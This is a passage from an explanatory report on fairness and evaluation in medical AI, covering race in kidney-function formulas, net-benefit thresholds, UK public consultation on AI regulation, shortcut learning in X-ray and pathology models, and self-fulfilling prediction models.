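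This is good evidence that the standard grade misses something real, and that patients' reports helped reveal it. It is weaker evidence for using the network to choose treatment. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and nobody knows which features of the knee it used. If surgeons used the network's score instead of the grade to judge who had both severe pain and severe disease, the share of Black patients' knees that could be considered for replacement would rise from 11% to 22%. Nobody knows whether those patients would do well after surgery, and no published trial appears to have tested this. Doctors still commonly use the standard grade.

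### Race in the kidney formula

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work badly. A formula that American laboratories adopted widely after 2009 calculated the estimate from creatinine, age and sex, then multiplied it by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants in their studies had higher creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function.

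The multiplier could delay a transplant. In the United States, a patient who is not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a kidney once the estimate falls to 20. Suppose a Black patient and a White patient have the same blood result, age and sex, and the formula gives both of them 18 before any adjustment. The White patient could start building up waiting time, but the multiplier would raise the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, which is too high to qualify.

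Medical students and doctors campaigned against the multiplier. In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force, which took evidence from scientists, clinicians and patients. In 2021 it recommended a new formula without race. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues write in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* that race-free estimates have since largely replaced the old ones.

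The label, measured kidney function, stayed the same, and the decision was about which inputs to use and who should bear the errors. Lesley Inker and colleagues (2021), who developed the new formula, found that the old one typically overestimated kidney function by 3.7 units in Black patients and by 0.5 in others. The new one underestimated it by 3.6 in Black patients and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The new formula is no more accurate for Black patients and less accurate for everyone else, but its errors now tend to speed up treatment for Black patients instead of delaying it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimates more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups, and the task force recommended using it more widely.

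Black patients with failing kidneys gained most. The national transplant network banned the old calculation in 2022, and from January 2023 it required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the multiplier had held back. By March 2024 more than 14,000 patients had been credited with extra waiting time, about two years on average, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant. Because there are too few kidneys, some other patients must have waited longer. Patients who are not Black may also get a diagnosis or referral later, since their estimates of kidney function are now higher. Some Black patients lose too, because a lower estimate can rule out a drug, reduce its dose or prevent someone from donating a kidney.

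The task force could not have decided whether to keep the old formula from accuracy figures alone. A statistician who wanted only the smallest average error might have kept it, but the task force had reasons to reject it, including the objection that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for biology.

### How a threshold weighs false alarms

Net benefit is a way of including such judgements in the assessment of a test. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed it in 2006. The formula is:

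net benefit = true positives/n − (false positives/n) × p/(1 − p)

Here n is the number of people tested and p is the lowest risk of disease at which a person would accept further tests. At exactly that risk, the person is indifferent, so the expected benefit of finding the disease, p times the benefit, must equal the expected harm of a needless test, (1 − p) times the harm. The harm of one false alarm is therefore p/(1 − p) times the benefit of finding one case. For a person who would accept further tests at a 5% risk, 19 false alarms do as much harm as finding one case does good. For someone whose threshold is 10%, the number is nine.

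In the earlier screening example, the test gave 90 true alarms and 990 false ones among 10,000 people. At p = 5%, the net benefit is 0.009 − 0.099 × 0.0526 = 0.0038. At p = 10%, it is 0.009 − 0.099 × 0.111 = −0.002.

| Risk at which a person would accept further tests | False alarms that equal one case found | Net benefit per 10,000 people, in cases found |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | +70 |
| 5% | 19 | +38 |
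| 8.3% | 11 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | −20 |
| 20% | 4 | −158 |

The test and the patients are the same in every row. The test would leave people who worry most about missing the disease better off, and people who strongly dislike unnecessary procedures worse off. The dividing line is 8.3%, the share of alarms that are correct. For someone who would accept further tests at a risk below about 0.1%, sending everyone for them would be better than using this test to select patients.

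Coots and colleagues used a closely related measure to study how much it matters whether a model uses a patient's race. They took existing models that use race to predict heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer, and averaged race out of the predictions. If the original models were right, the new predictions were clearly wrong for some groups. For example, they understated Black patients' risk of heart disease. Yet at least 95% of people would have received the same recommendation, and the rest were mostly close to the threshold, where treatment brings little gain or loss. For heart disease, the benefit of using the race-free model was equivalent to finding 388 cases per 10,000 people, and using race added the equivalent of only about two more.

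Whether to use race matters more when treatment is scarce, because the number of places then sets the cut-off, and people just below it may have a great deal to gain. In the simulation, if only the quarter of people at highest risk could have statins, using race would add about 80 per 10,000 for Black patients. For kidney transplants, however, removing race helped Black patients. If the aim is to help the patients in greatest need, a general rule for or against using race would therefore be wrong in one of these cases.

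### What people in Britain said they wanted

The UK's National Commission consulted the public about AI in health care and gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people, according to MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026). Most of them probably responded through surveys.

The most detailed discussions took place in March and April 2026. Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* describes three workshops with 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff, who broadly reflected the wider population. Participants heard from experts and considered real uses of AI before agreeing on principles. They put accuracy first and generally expected a tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician with enough time. They wanted human oversight, especially of diagnosis, and stricter rules for riskier uses. Thornton, Gardner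 and colleagues (2026), in *The public's views on the regulation of AI in health care*, combined these findings with polling and concluded that people largely support AI in health care if it has strong safeguards.

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a larger survey. Between July and October 2025, 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff took part, mostly online. Researchers telephoned 240 people at risk of digital exclusion. Members of the public had to choose which of two aims mattered more.

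| First aim | Chose it | Second aim | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lot of evidence that tools work | 72% | Tools available quickly | 28% |
| Strict rules | 71% | Encouraging companies to develop AI in the UK | 29% |
| A human checks the output | 70% | Test results as quickly as possible | 30% |
| Tools as accurate as possible | 50% | Being able to explain the results | 50% |
| Health advice as quickly as possible | 45% | Advice always from a person | 55% |

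The Health Foundation also commissioned a survey in December 2025 of 2,214 adults from a panel that Ipsos recruits by randomly selecting addresses. People were most comfortable with AI for administrative work and least comfortable with it for deciding which patients to see first. King's College London describes a separate Focaldata poll of 2,093 adults in March 2026, in which 76% wanted official approval of AI tools for patient care even if it slowed adoption. King's Health Partners (2026) reports that only 17% in the same poll thought doctors should be free to choose tools without that approval.

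These findings support regulation and careful testing, but they offer little guidance on labels or thresholds. Even "accuracy first" doesn't settle the choice, because a regulator who took it literally could choose the worse tool. The pneumonia rules with the most correct predictions, for example, were nearly useless. Opinion was also evenly split between accuracy and explanation, so neither side in the argument over opaque models can claim that the public agrees with it.

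### Bringing preferences into a technical choice

A panel of patients could help set a threshold without learning any statistics. Its members could choose a row from a table like the one for the pneumonia project, or say how many unnecessary scans they would accept to find one more cancer. If the answer is 19, the threshold is 1/(19 + 1), or 5%. Answers can change with the wording of the question, so a panel should see the same choice in several forms and have time to discuss it.

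To choose a label, the panel could say what a programme is for, and experts could then find the label that best measures it. The three cases support this division of work. Economists and doctors with access to the data discovered that cost understated Black patients' needs, and researchers, not patients, chose to train a network on pain. A panel that heard only that the software predicted "health needs" would probably have approved it. Lay members need someone to show them which patients would move up or down the list under each label.

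Some decisions do not need the same answer for everyone. Suppose half of the people in the screening example would accept further tests at a 5% risk and the other half at 10%. The average net benefit is slightly positive (+0.0009), but routinely offering the test to everyone would harm half of them by their own standards. A doctor could instead explain the likely results and let each person decide. Individual choice does not work for allocating kidneys or places in a care programme, because giving one to a patient leaves fewer for others, so everyone has to follow the same rule.

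It is then hard to say whose preferences should count. In the Health Foundation's survey, 54% of the public and 80% of NHS staff supported AI for patient care. Among people in the lowest of six social groups, which includes casual workers and people who depend on state benefits, 22% expected AI to improve care and 28% expected it to make care worse. The Commission also held online workshops with 26 young people, unpaid carers and people with a learning disability, partly because larger exercises can easily miss such groups. Participants with a learning disability wanted a much higher standard of safety for high-stakes decisions. Workshops this small can bring out objections that don't show up in survey averages, though the participants can't represent everyone in their groups.

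Majority voting would be a poor way to choose the target. White patients made up 88% of the sample in the study of Optum's software, and they held more of the places when the label was cost. They might have voted to change it out of fairness, but Black patients' care should not depend on that. Laws against discrimination have to limit what a panel can choose, and the panel should include people who would suffer from each kind of error. For cancer screening, that means both people whose cancer a doctor missed and people who had unnecessary surgery. Taxpayers and insurers also have a legitimate interest, since money spent on one programme is not available for another.

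Preferences can also conflict with evidence. In the same Health Foundation survey, 36% of the public disagreed that AI is more accurate than a doctor at diagnosing illness, and 24% agreed. Whether AI is more accurate depends on the tool and the disease, and researchers can test it, so a regulator should not settle the question by public opinion. The wish for a human check is harder to classify. Some people may want one because they think it prevents mistakes, which researchers can also test. Others may want a person to answer for the decision or to talk to them about it, and accuracy figures could not show that they are wrong.

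The Commission recommended continued public involvement, which HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* lists alongside treating health equity as part of safety. Workshop participants ranked accuracy first and also wanted human oversight of diagnosis. If trials of a particular tool showed that a clinician's check made its results less accurate, the regulator would have to give up some accuracy or some oversight, and it should consult a panel of patients on the trial results before deciding which.

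## Can anyone tell which correlations a model relies on?

A panel of patients, a doctor or a regulator can approve or reject a correlation only if somebody can show that the model uses it. In a readable model, anyone can look up the weight on asthma. A neural network for X-rays has no such weight, so researchers have to run experiments to find out what it relies on. They can now test fairly well for a cue they already suspect, but no method can yet rule out that a network relies on cues nobody has thought of.

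### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested pneumonia detectors on 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient care network in Indiana. Of Mount Sinai's images, 34.2% were labeled positive for pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the others. Most of Mount Sinai's patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department, and the researchers counted an image there as positive even if the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility.

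A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. It did so much better on the mixture because the two hospitals had different pneumonia rates, which made telling them apart a large part of the task. Ranking every patient by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without looking at the X-rays, gives an AUC of 0.861.

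A second network, trained to identify the hospital each image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have hidden the hospital, since most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own to identify it.

Zech and colleagues tested whether networks use such clues by building five training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals.

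| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal across the hospitals the network was trained on, recognising the hospital didn't help, and the network did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it scored higher at the training hospitals and lower in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia, but they all differ in the same direction.

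A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The emergency department used a different manufacturer's machines and stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked through the images.

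### COVID-19 detectors that used image markings

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built similar networks from similar data. The 408 positive images came mostly from figures in scientific papers, and the negative ones came from the NIH. A network could therefore use differences between the two sources, such as an arrow drawn on a figure, to predict the disease.

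The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on images from elsewhere, even though the positive and negative cases they were trained on came from the same region. Using simpler networks did not improve the results, and neither did counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

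The researchers then swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. They also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture also raised the predicted odds. The networks had probably learned some real signs of disease in the lungs, but DeGrave and colleagues concluded that these accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

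### Race in scans

The markers were at least visible, whereas radiologists generally thought it impossible to tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict the race that patients had reported. On images from outside the training data, the networks' AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for chest X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms.

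The obvious explanations did not account for how the networks identified race from X-rays. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61, and a model combining age, sex, disease and body size with only about 0.65. Removing bone-density information made little difference to the networks. In most cases, they did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole, and they still worked after the researchers had filtered out so much that no anatomy was recognisable. A developer therefore cannot remove race from an X-ray by cropping it, and nobody knows which features to look for.

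The networks in these experiments learned to identify race because the researchers trained them to. A network trained to find disease might learn this too, and Gichoya and colleagues did recover race from the internal features of disease detectors. They warned that such models could be using race, but recovering it from their features does not show that they were.

### Correlation, encoding and use

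People often confuse three claims about a cue. A cue correlates with a disease if the two occur together in the records. A network encodes the cue if someone can recover it from the numbers the network computes on the way to its answer. The network uses the cue if changing only the cue would change the answer.

Researchers can check a dataset for a correlation before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one kind of cue. These detectors could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This is a useful warning about COVIDx, but it does not show that a particular network learned either cue, and the other three collections may still contain other such cues.

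To test whether a trained network encodes a cue, researchers usually freeze the network, remove its last layer and train a new one to predict the cue from what remains. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that successful prediction doesn't prove the network uses the cue for diagnosis. Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, a and b, and scores disease as a + b. Suppose also that a − b is positive for one brand of scanner and negative for another. An image with a = 3 and b = 1 and an image with a = 1 and b = 3 come from different scanners, but both get a disease score of 4. The new layer could identify the scanner from a and b, although the scanner has no effect on the diagnosis.

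A network can contain information that it does not use. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) examined a network that identifies fetal body parts in ultrasound images. A new last layer could identify the scanner with an AUC of 0.914, but its weights pointed in a different direction from those that identified the body part, which suggests that the network was not using the scanner. As a check, the researchers trained another network on data in which most images of each body part came from one scanner. The two sets of weights moved closer together, while accuracy stayed about the same. The method could still miss cases where a network relies on the scanner, because the scanner and body-part scores can rise and fall together even if their weights point in different directions.

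*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) provides the clearest evidence that what a network encodes is a poor guide to what it relies on. It compared two groups of networks that detect fluid around the lungs. Both encoded age about equally well, so that a new last layer could predict it to within about nine years on average. But performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age in the group trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% in the group trained on data that exaggerated the link between age and disease.

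### What each method can prove

#### Testing at new sites

A model can lose accuracy at a new hospital because it relied on a shortcut that doesn't work there, because the images are poorer, or because the hospital labels the disease differently. The drop in accuracy alone is not enough to identify the cause.

An unchanged score doesn't prove that a model is safe either, because some shortcuts work across hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals as well as at the original ones. A COVID-19 detector that relied on either cue could therefore keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital.

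Zech and colleagues give a more dangerous example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" also show a drain. A network that relies on drains could score well in every hospital that treats the condition, yet miss untreated patients. Testing it on patients without drains would expose the fault, but someone would first have to suspect that drains were affecting the results.

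#### Altering a suspected cue

The marker swap was convincing because it changed only the marker, not the patient's lungs. It also works when the test data share the training data's bias. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) points out that ordinary accuracy figures cannot reveal a shortcut in that case.

Researchers can easily move a metal token in an X-ray, but they can't cut out an enlarged heart and paste in a normal one, so they now use image generators. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that adds a chosen disease to a real X-ray and is designed to keep the rest of the patient's anatomy. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. The researchers then added one disease at a time to normal X-rays and ran four existing models on them. In every model, adding one disease changed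 the predictions for all the others tested. For instance, adding fluid in the lungs changed the predicted chance of a hernia.

Some of those changes may have been correct. The program often enlarged the heart when the researchers had asked for something else, so a model that then reported an enlarged heart was right. The edits may also alter the image in ways too subtle for people to see. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) notes more generally that with generated images it can be hard to separate the behaviour of the model under test from the effects of the generator. Its method avoids a generator by transferring evidence the model already uses into a chosen region of the image.

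#### Heat maps

Heat maps are a good source of suspicions, as when they led DeGrave and colleagues to the markers, but they are much weaker as proof. A heat map shows which parts of an image influenced a network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If the lungs are highlighted, the network may be responding to pneumonia or to the texture that a particular scanner gives to lungs.

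Heat maps also work poorly for cues that are spread across the image. When Gichoya and colleagues covered the areas that heat maps had marked as important for predicting race, the AUC fell but was still at least 0.67. Someone who looked only at the marked areas would have missed much of what the network could use.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) adds that people usually inspect heat maps one image at a time and assume that the cue is visible to a human. Its alternative method ranks image regions by importance across a whole dataset, then compares the rankings for the network under test, a network trained on balanced data and a network trained to predict a trait such as sex. If the tested network's ranking resembles the sex-predicting network's more than it should, the tested network may be using sex as a cue. This is more systematic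 than looking at individual images, but the evidence is still a correlation.

#### Varying what a network encodes

Brown and colleagues tested for shortcuts by giving each network a second task, predicting the patient's age, and varying how strongly training rewarded or punished success at it. This produced 125 networks that ranged from encoding age very well to hardly encoding it at all. They then measured how unequal each network's errors were across ages. If errors become more equal as networks encode age less well, age is probably acting as a shortcut.

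The table gives the results on a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive number means that networks encoding more of the attribute were also less fair.

| Condition and training data | Attribute | Link between encoding and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid around the lungs, original data | Age | 0.22 |
| Fluid around the lungs, data biased by age | Age | 0.67 |
| Fluid around the lungs, data balanced by age | Age | −0.12 (not significant) |
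| Enlarged heart | Race | 0.47 |
| Acne | Age | 0.18 (not significant) |

The test correctly identified the dataset that the researchers had biased. The acne result is more surprising. The test found no significant evidence of a shortcut (p = 0.07), even though patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more cases in older people. Brown and colleagues concluded that something other than a shortcut explained the difference. They may be right, but a result this close to significance is only weak evidence against a shortcut.

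The test requires someone to name the attribute, record it for every patient and train many versions of the network. A hospital that has bought a finished product cannot run the test without the maker's help. A regulator could require makers to run it, at least for age and sex, which hospitals routinely record.

#### Combining detectors

Running many tests still requires judgement. *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 automatic shortcut detectors. Three raised an alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree eliminated the false alarms on those data. On real chest X-rays, five to eight of the 13 detectors reported a problem related to patients' sex. After the researchers excluded the unreliable detectors, only two to five of the remaining ten did. Many of these detectors test whether a model encodes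 information such as sex, so even complete agreement among them would not prove that the model uses it.

### Tissue slides that reveal the laboratory

The same problem has appeared in pathology, where cancer detectors are now built on foundation models trained on millions of microscope images. Each laboratory cuts, stains and scans tissue differently. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten such models and found only one that represented biology more strongly than the medical centre a sample came from, and then only slightly. When cancer classifiers built on these models made mistakes, they tended to confuse a sample with other kinds of cancer from the same centre, which is evidence that the classifiers use the information about the centre that the models encode.

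A larger study, whose first results were public by late 2025, appeared in Nature Communications in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part, it tested 20 models on about 100,000 pieces of tissue images from 34 centres. The researchers could identify the hospital each image came from using the models' features, with 88% to 98% accuracy. Some models grouped images more by hospital than by whether the tissue was healthy or cancerous. One classifier labelled a clearly malignant sample normal with high confidence because the sample came from a hospital it associated with healthy tissue.

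None of the 20 models was fully robust, and their robustness scores in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) ranged widely, from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher. Aignostics, a company that helped run the study, also uses the test to promote its own newer model, but the data and code are public, so others can check the scores. A good average may still hide local failures. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) found that where a model failed, and how badly, depended on the context. A hospital choosing between these models would therefore learn more from results on slides like its own than from a ranking.

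### When the cue may be a real risk factor

Nobody wants a diagnosis to depend on a metal token, but it is harder to decide how much a network should use age, sex and ancestry, because they can affect the risk of disease. Brown and colleagues mention that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin. Ignoring such facts may make a network less accurate, but relying on them too heavily will make it miss breast cancer in men and melanoma in people with dark skin.

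Suppose a disease affects 2% of younger patients and 10% of older ones, and a faint shadow on the X-ray is five times as common in people with the disease as in people without it. A younger patient with the shadow then has about a 9% risk, and an older one about 36%. If the two groups are the same size, a network that cannot use age estimates the risk at about 24% for both. With a threshold of 30%, it would not flag the older patients with the shadow, whereas a network that uses age would.

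Now suppose that the difference exists only in the training data, perhaps because the older patients came from a hospital that treats severe cases, and that the true rate is 6% at every age. Then 24% is right for everyone, and the network that uses age gives younger patients a falsely reassuring 9%. Checking only whether a network uses age would not distinguish this case from one in which the difference is real. That requires knowing how common the disease is at each age among the patients the hospital will actually see.

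Unequal error rates between groups don't establish which correlations a model relies on either. Glocker and colleagues studied two large X-ray collections in which patients of different races also differed in age and in how often they had each disease. When they resampled the test patients to correct for such differences, the gap in errors between groups shrank.

Brown and colleagues define a shortcut as an effect of an attribute, such as age or race, that makes a model less fair without considerably improving its performance, so somebody has to decide how much improvement is considerable. The loss of accuracy from removing an attribute also varied. For fluid around the lungs, networks that encoded less age were slightly fairer but less accurate. For an enlarged heart, some networks were fairer with respect to race and just as accurate, so there was little reason to keep the original. The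 researchers had also decided beforehand to treat race as a social category, and so as something like a spurious correlation. That choice is reasonable for an enlarged heart, but they did not base it on the X-rays.

### Whether corrections survive a move

Developers can try to remove a shortcut by changing the data or the training. The simplest method is rebalancing, which shows the network more examples of rare combinations, such as women with a disease that mostly affects men in the records. Another, adversarial training, adds a second classifier that tries to recover the unwanted cue, and rewards the main network for making it fail:

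total penalty = penalty for diagnostic errors − λ × penalty for errors about the cue

A larger λ allows a greater loss of diagnostic accuracy in order to hide the cue. A third method splits the network's features into two parts, one for the disease and one for the cue, and penalises any statistical link between them.

In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared these methods on handwritten digits, chest X-rays and eye scans. The methods helped when the shortcut in the training data was strong, and rebalancing worked best when combined with a method that separates features. Some networks with similar accuracy differed in how well they had separated the cue from the disease, so accuracy alone did not show whether the correction had worked.

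Adding edited X-rays to the training data can also reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts. In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals* (2026), this cut a measure of shortcut reliance from 0.593 to 0.115 under the strongest bias. Duplicating rare cases worked less well.

Most of this evidence comes from shortcuts that researchers chose and could measure. At a new hospital, the scanners, patients and labels may all change together. The best direct evidence from chest X-rays comes from Cooke and colleagues, who tested their models on outside collections. Training with edited images improved the AUC for five of six conditions by 1% to 11%, but models trained on far more real images still did better on those collections. The edited images also introduced a new error. Each contained only one added disease, so the network learned to underestimate one disease when another was present.

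Pathology results are similarly mixed. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) penalised sensitivity to technical differences and tested this on 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients. The classifiers became more robust and more accurate, which suggests that removing a purely technical cue need not reduce accuracy. But *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that correcting the stain colours and the models' features did not eliminate the drop in performance between centres.

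Achara and colleagues warn that improvements from such corrections do not necessarily last when conditions change, but Cajas and colleagues cite work in which models that encoded less demographic information did better at other hospitals. Both can be true, since a correction for sex does not protect against the effects of a new scanner. Researchers have also done too little testing to say how often corrections last. Of 322 published studies that Phuntsho and colleagues used to compare ways of adapting foundation models to medical images, only 97 included a version tested on outside data.

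### What would settle the question

The most useful experiment would be a blind test of the detection methods. One team would train a set of diagnostic networks, planting known shortcuts in some and leaving others as clean as possible. Other teams would then try to identify which networks had shortcuts and what those shortcuts were, without a list of possibilities. Cajas and colleagues did part of this with artificial numbers, but a convincing test needs real images and cues as diffuse as the one for race. It should count false alarms as well as hits, because a method that flags every network is useless to a regulator.

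For technical cues, laboratories could scan the same slides on several machines. Any change in the diagnosis would then come from the scanner, since no image generator would be involved. For age, sex and ancestry, researchers would need reliable rates of disease in the patients a tool will serve. They would also need enough unusual cases, such as men with breast cancer, to measure the tool's errors on those cases separately.

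Developers could run corrected and uncorrected versions of the same model silently in several new hospitals. They should report results separately for patients without the usual cue, such as people with a collapsed lung and no drain. If the corrected versions did consistently better for these patients, hospitals would have good reason to demand such corrections. If blind testers could find planted cues that nobody had suggested to them, a regulator could reasonably ask for an account of what a model relies on before approving it. If they could find only the cues they were told to look for, a regulator could honestly approve only a list of the cues that someone had tested.

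## Does accurate prediction lead to better patient outcomes?

A model that doesn't rely on shortcuts can still harm patients, because its effect depends on what people do with its predictions. Developers usually report a model's AUC and calibration on past patients, and hospitals often keep checking the same figures once the model is in use. In doing so, they assume that accurate predictions lead doctors to make better decisions. They often do, but a model can predict well and still lead doctors to treat the wrong people. The few trials that have measured patients' health have mostly found small effects or none.

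### A prediction that makes itself come true

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) illustrates the problem with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to patients near the end of life. Because the treatment has side effects, experts advise giving it to fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival, reasoning that the side effects are worthwhile for them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre stops treating the patients whom radiotherapy was helping.

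Suppose a centre gives radiotherapy to 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones, and 60 of the first group and 40 of the second survive for six months. The treatment makes no difference to the slow group, but only 25 of the fast group would survive without it. A model correctly predicts the 60% and 40% survival rates. If the centre then stops treating the fast group, 15 more patients die within six months.

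Because this model gives each patient one of only two scores, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity here is the share of survivors it rated more likely to survive, and specificity is the share of patients who died that it rated less likely to survive.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
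| Survivors with fast tumours | 40 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Sensitivity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 60/85 = 0.71 |
| Specificity | 60/100 = 0.60 | 75/115 = 0.65 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.68 |

A centre that monitored only the AUC would think the model had improved. Doctors do use predictions to decide who gets intensive treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention the Manchester score for small cell lung cancer, which helps doctors avoid such treatment for patients who are likely to do badly anyway.

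### What the proof establishes

The proof covers a simple case, in which a model f predicts an outcome from one yes-or-no fact x about the patient, and doctors treat the patient if f(x) is above a threshold λ. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than under the old way of treating them.

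The paper's main theorem is that some models are both harmful and self-fulfilling. It rests on three main assumptions: doctors treated either everybody or nobody before the model was introduced, they treat one group and not the other afterwards, and the mix of patients stays the same.

Two further results establish when this happens. A model is self-fulfilling if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group, as when radiotherapy never shortens survival. It is harmful if doctors withdraw a treatment that was helping a group, or start one that hurts it. Only one group's treatment changes, so only that group's outcomes can change. The AUC rises if this widens the gap in outcomes between the two groups and falls if it narrows the gap. In the radiotherapy case, patients with fast-growing tumours were already doing worse, and losing the treatment widened the gap.

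Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past patients, so a high AUC in external validation does not rule out harm. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also ran simulations with a range of ordinary treatment effects. Harmful models appeared even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1.

A model can also improve patient outcomes while its measured accuracy falls. Suppose that 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack without treatment. Doctors use a model to identify the high-risk group and give them a drug that halves their risk, which prevents 15 heart attacks. The two groups' risks are now closer, so the model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.56. A hospital that withdrew the model because of this fall would lose the benefit to patients.

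What a change in AUC means therefore depends on how doctors treated patients before and whom they treat now:

| Treatment before the model | Patients treated with the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Those likely to do badly | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Those likely to do badly | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Those likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Those likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |

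Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this offers a new way to interpret results such as the low AUC of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan. That is possible in principle, but the model's poor results on early predictions suggest a weakness in the model itself.

#### A model that stays calibrated

A calibration check would have exposed the radiotherapy problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 25% survived. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then for every group of patients, either the treatment did not change or the change had no effect on the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for deciding treatment.

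That conclusion is a little too strong, because it is based only on the outcome the model predicts. If the centre had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, their survival would have stayed at 60% and the model would have remained calibrated. A hundred people would also have avoided the side effects, which was the purpose of the policy.

The theorem shows a risk of updating a model. If the centre retrained its model on patients treated under the new policy, the model would learn to predict 25% survival for fast tumours. It would then be perfectly calibrated, but its predictions would no longer show that 40% of these patients used to survive.

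### Limits of the result and what to monitor

Few hospitals treat everybody or nobody, most models use many facts about a patient, and doctors do not follow thresholds mechanically. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave these cases to later work, so a hospital cannot look up its own situation in the table. An AUC can also change because different patients arrive, or by chance. With 200 patients before the change and 200 after, chance alone would move the AUC by 0.08 or more about one time in ten. Despite these limits, one realistic counterexample is enough to refute the assumption that good prediction is sufficient to improve patient outcomes.

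Hospitals should instead record who receives treatment and how patients fare, separately for groups chosen in advance. At the cancer centre, overall survival would fall from 50% to 42.5%, but survival among patients with fast tumours would fall from 40% to 25%, which is much easier to notice. Comparing results before and after a model is introduced can still mislead, because a new drug or a staffing change may coincide with it.

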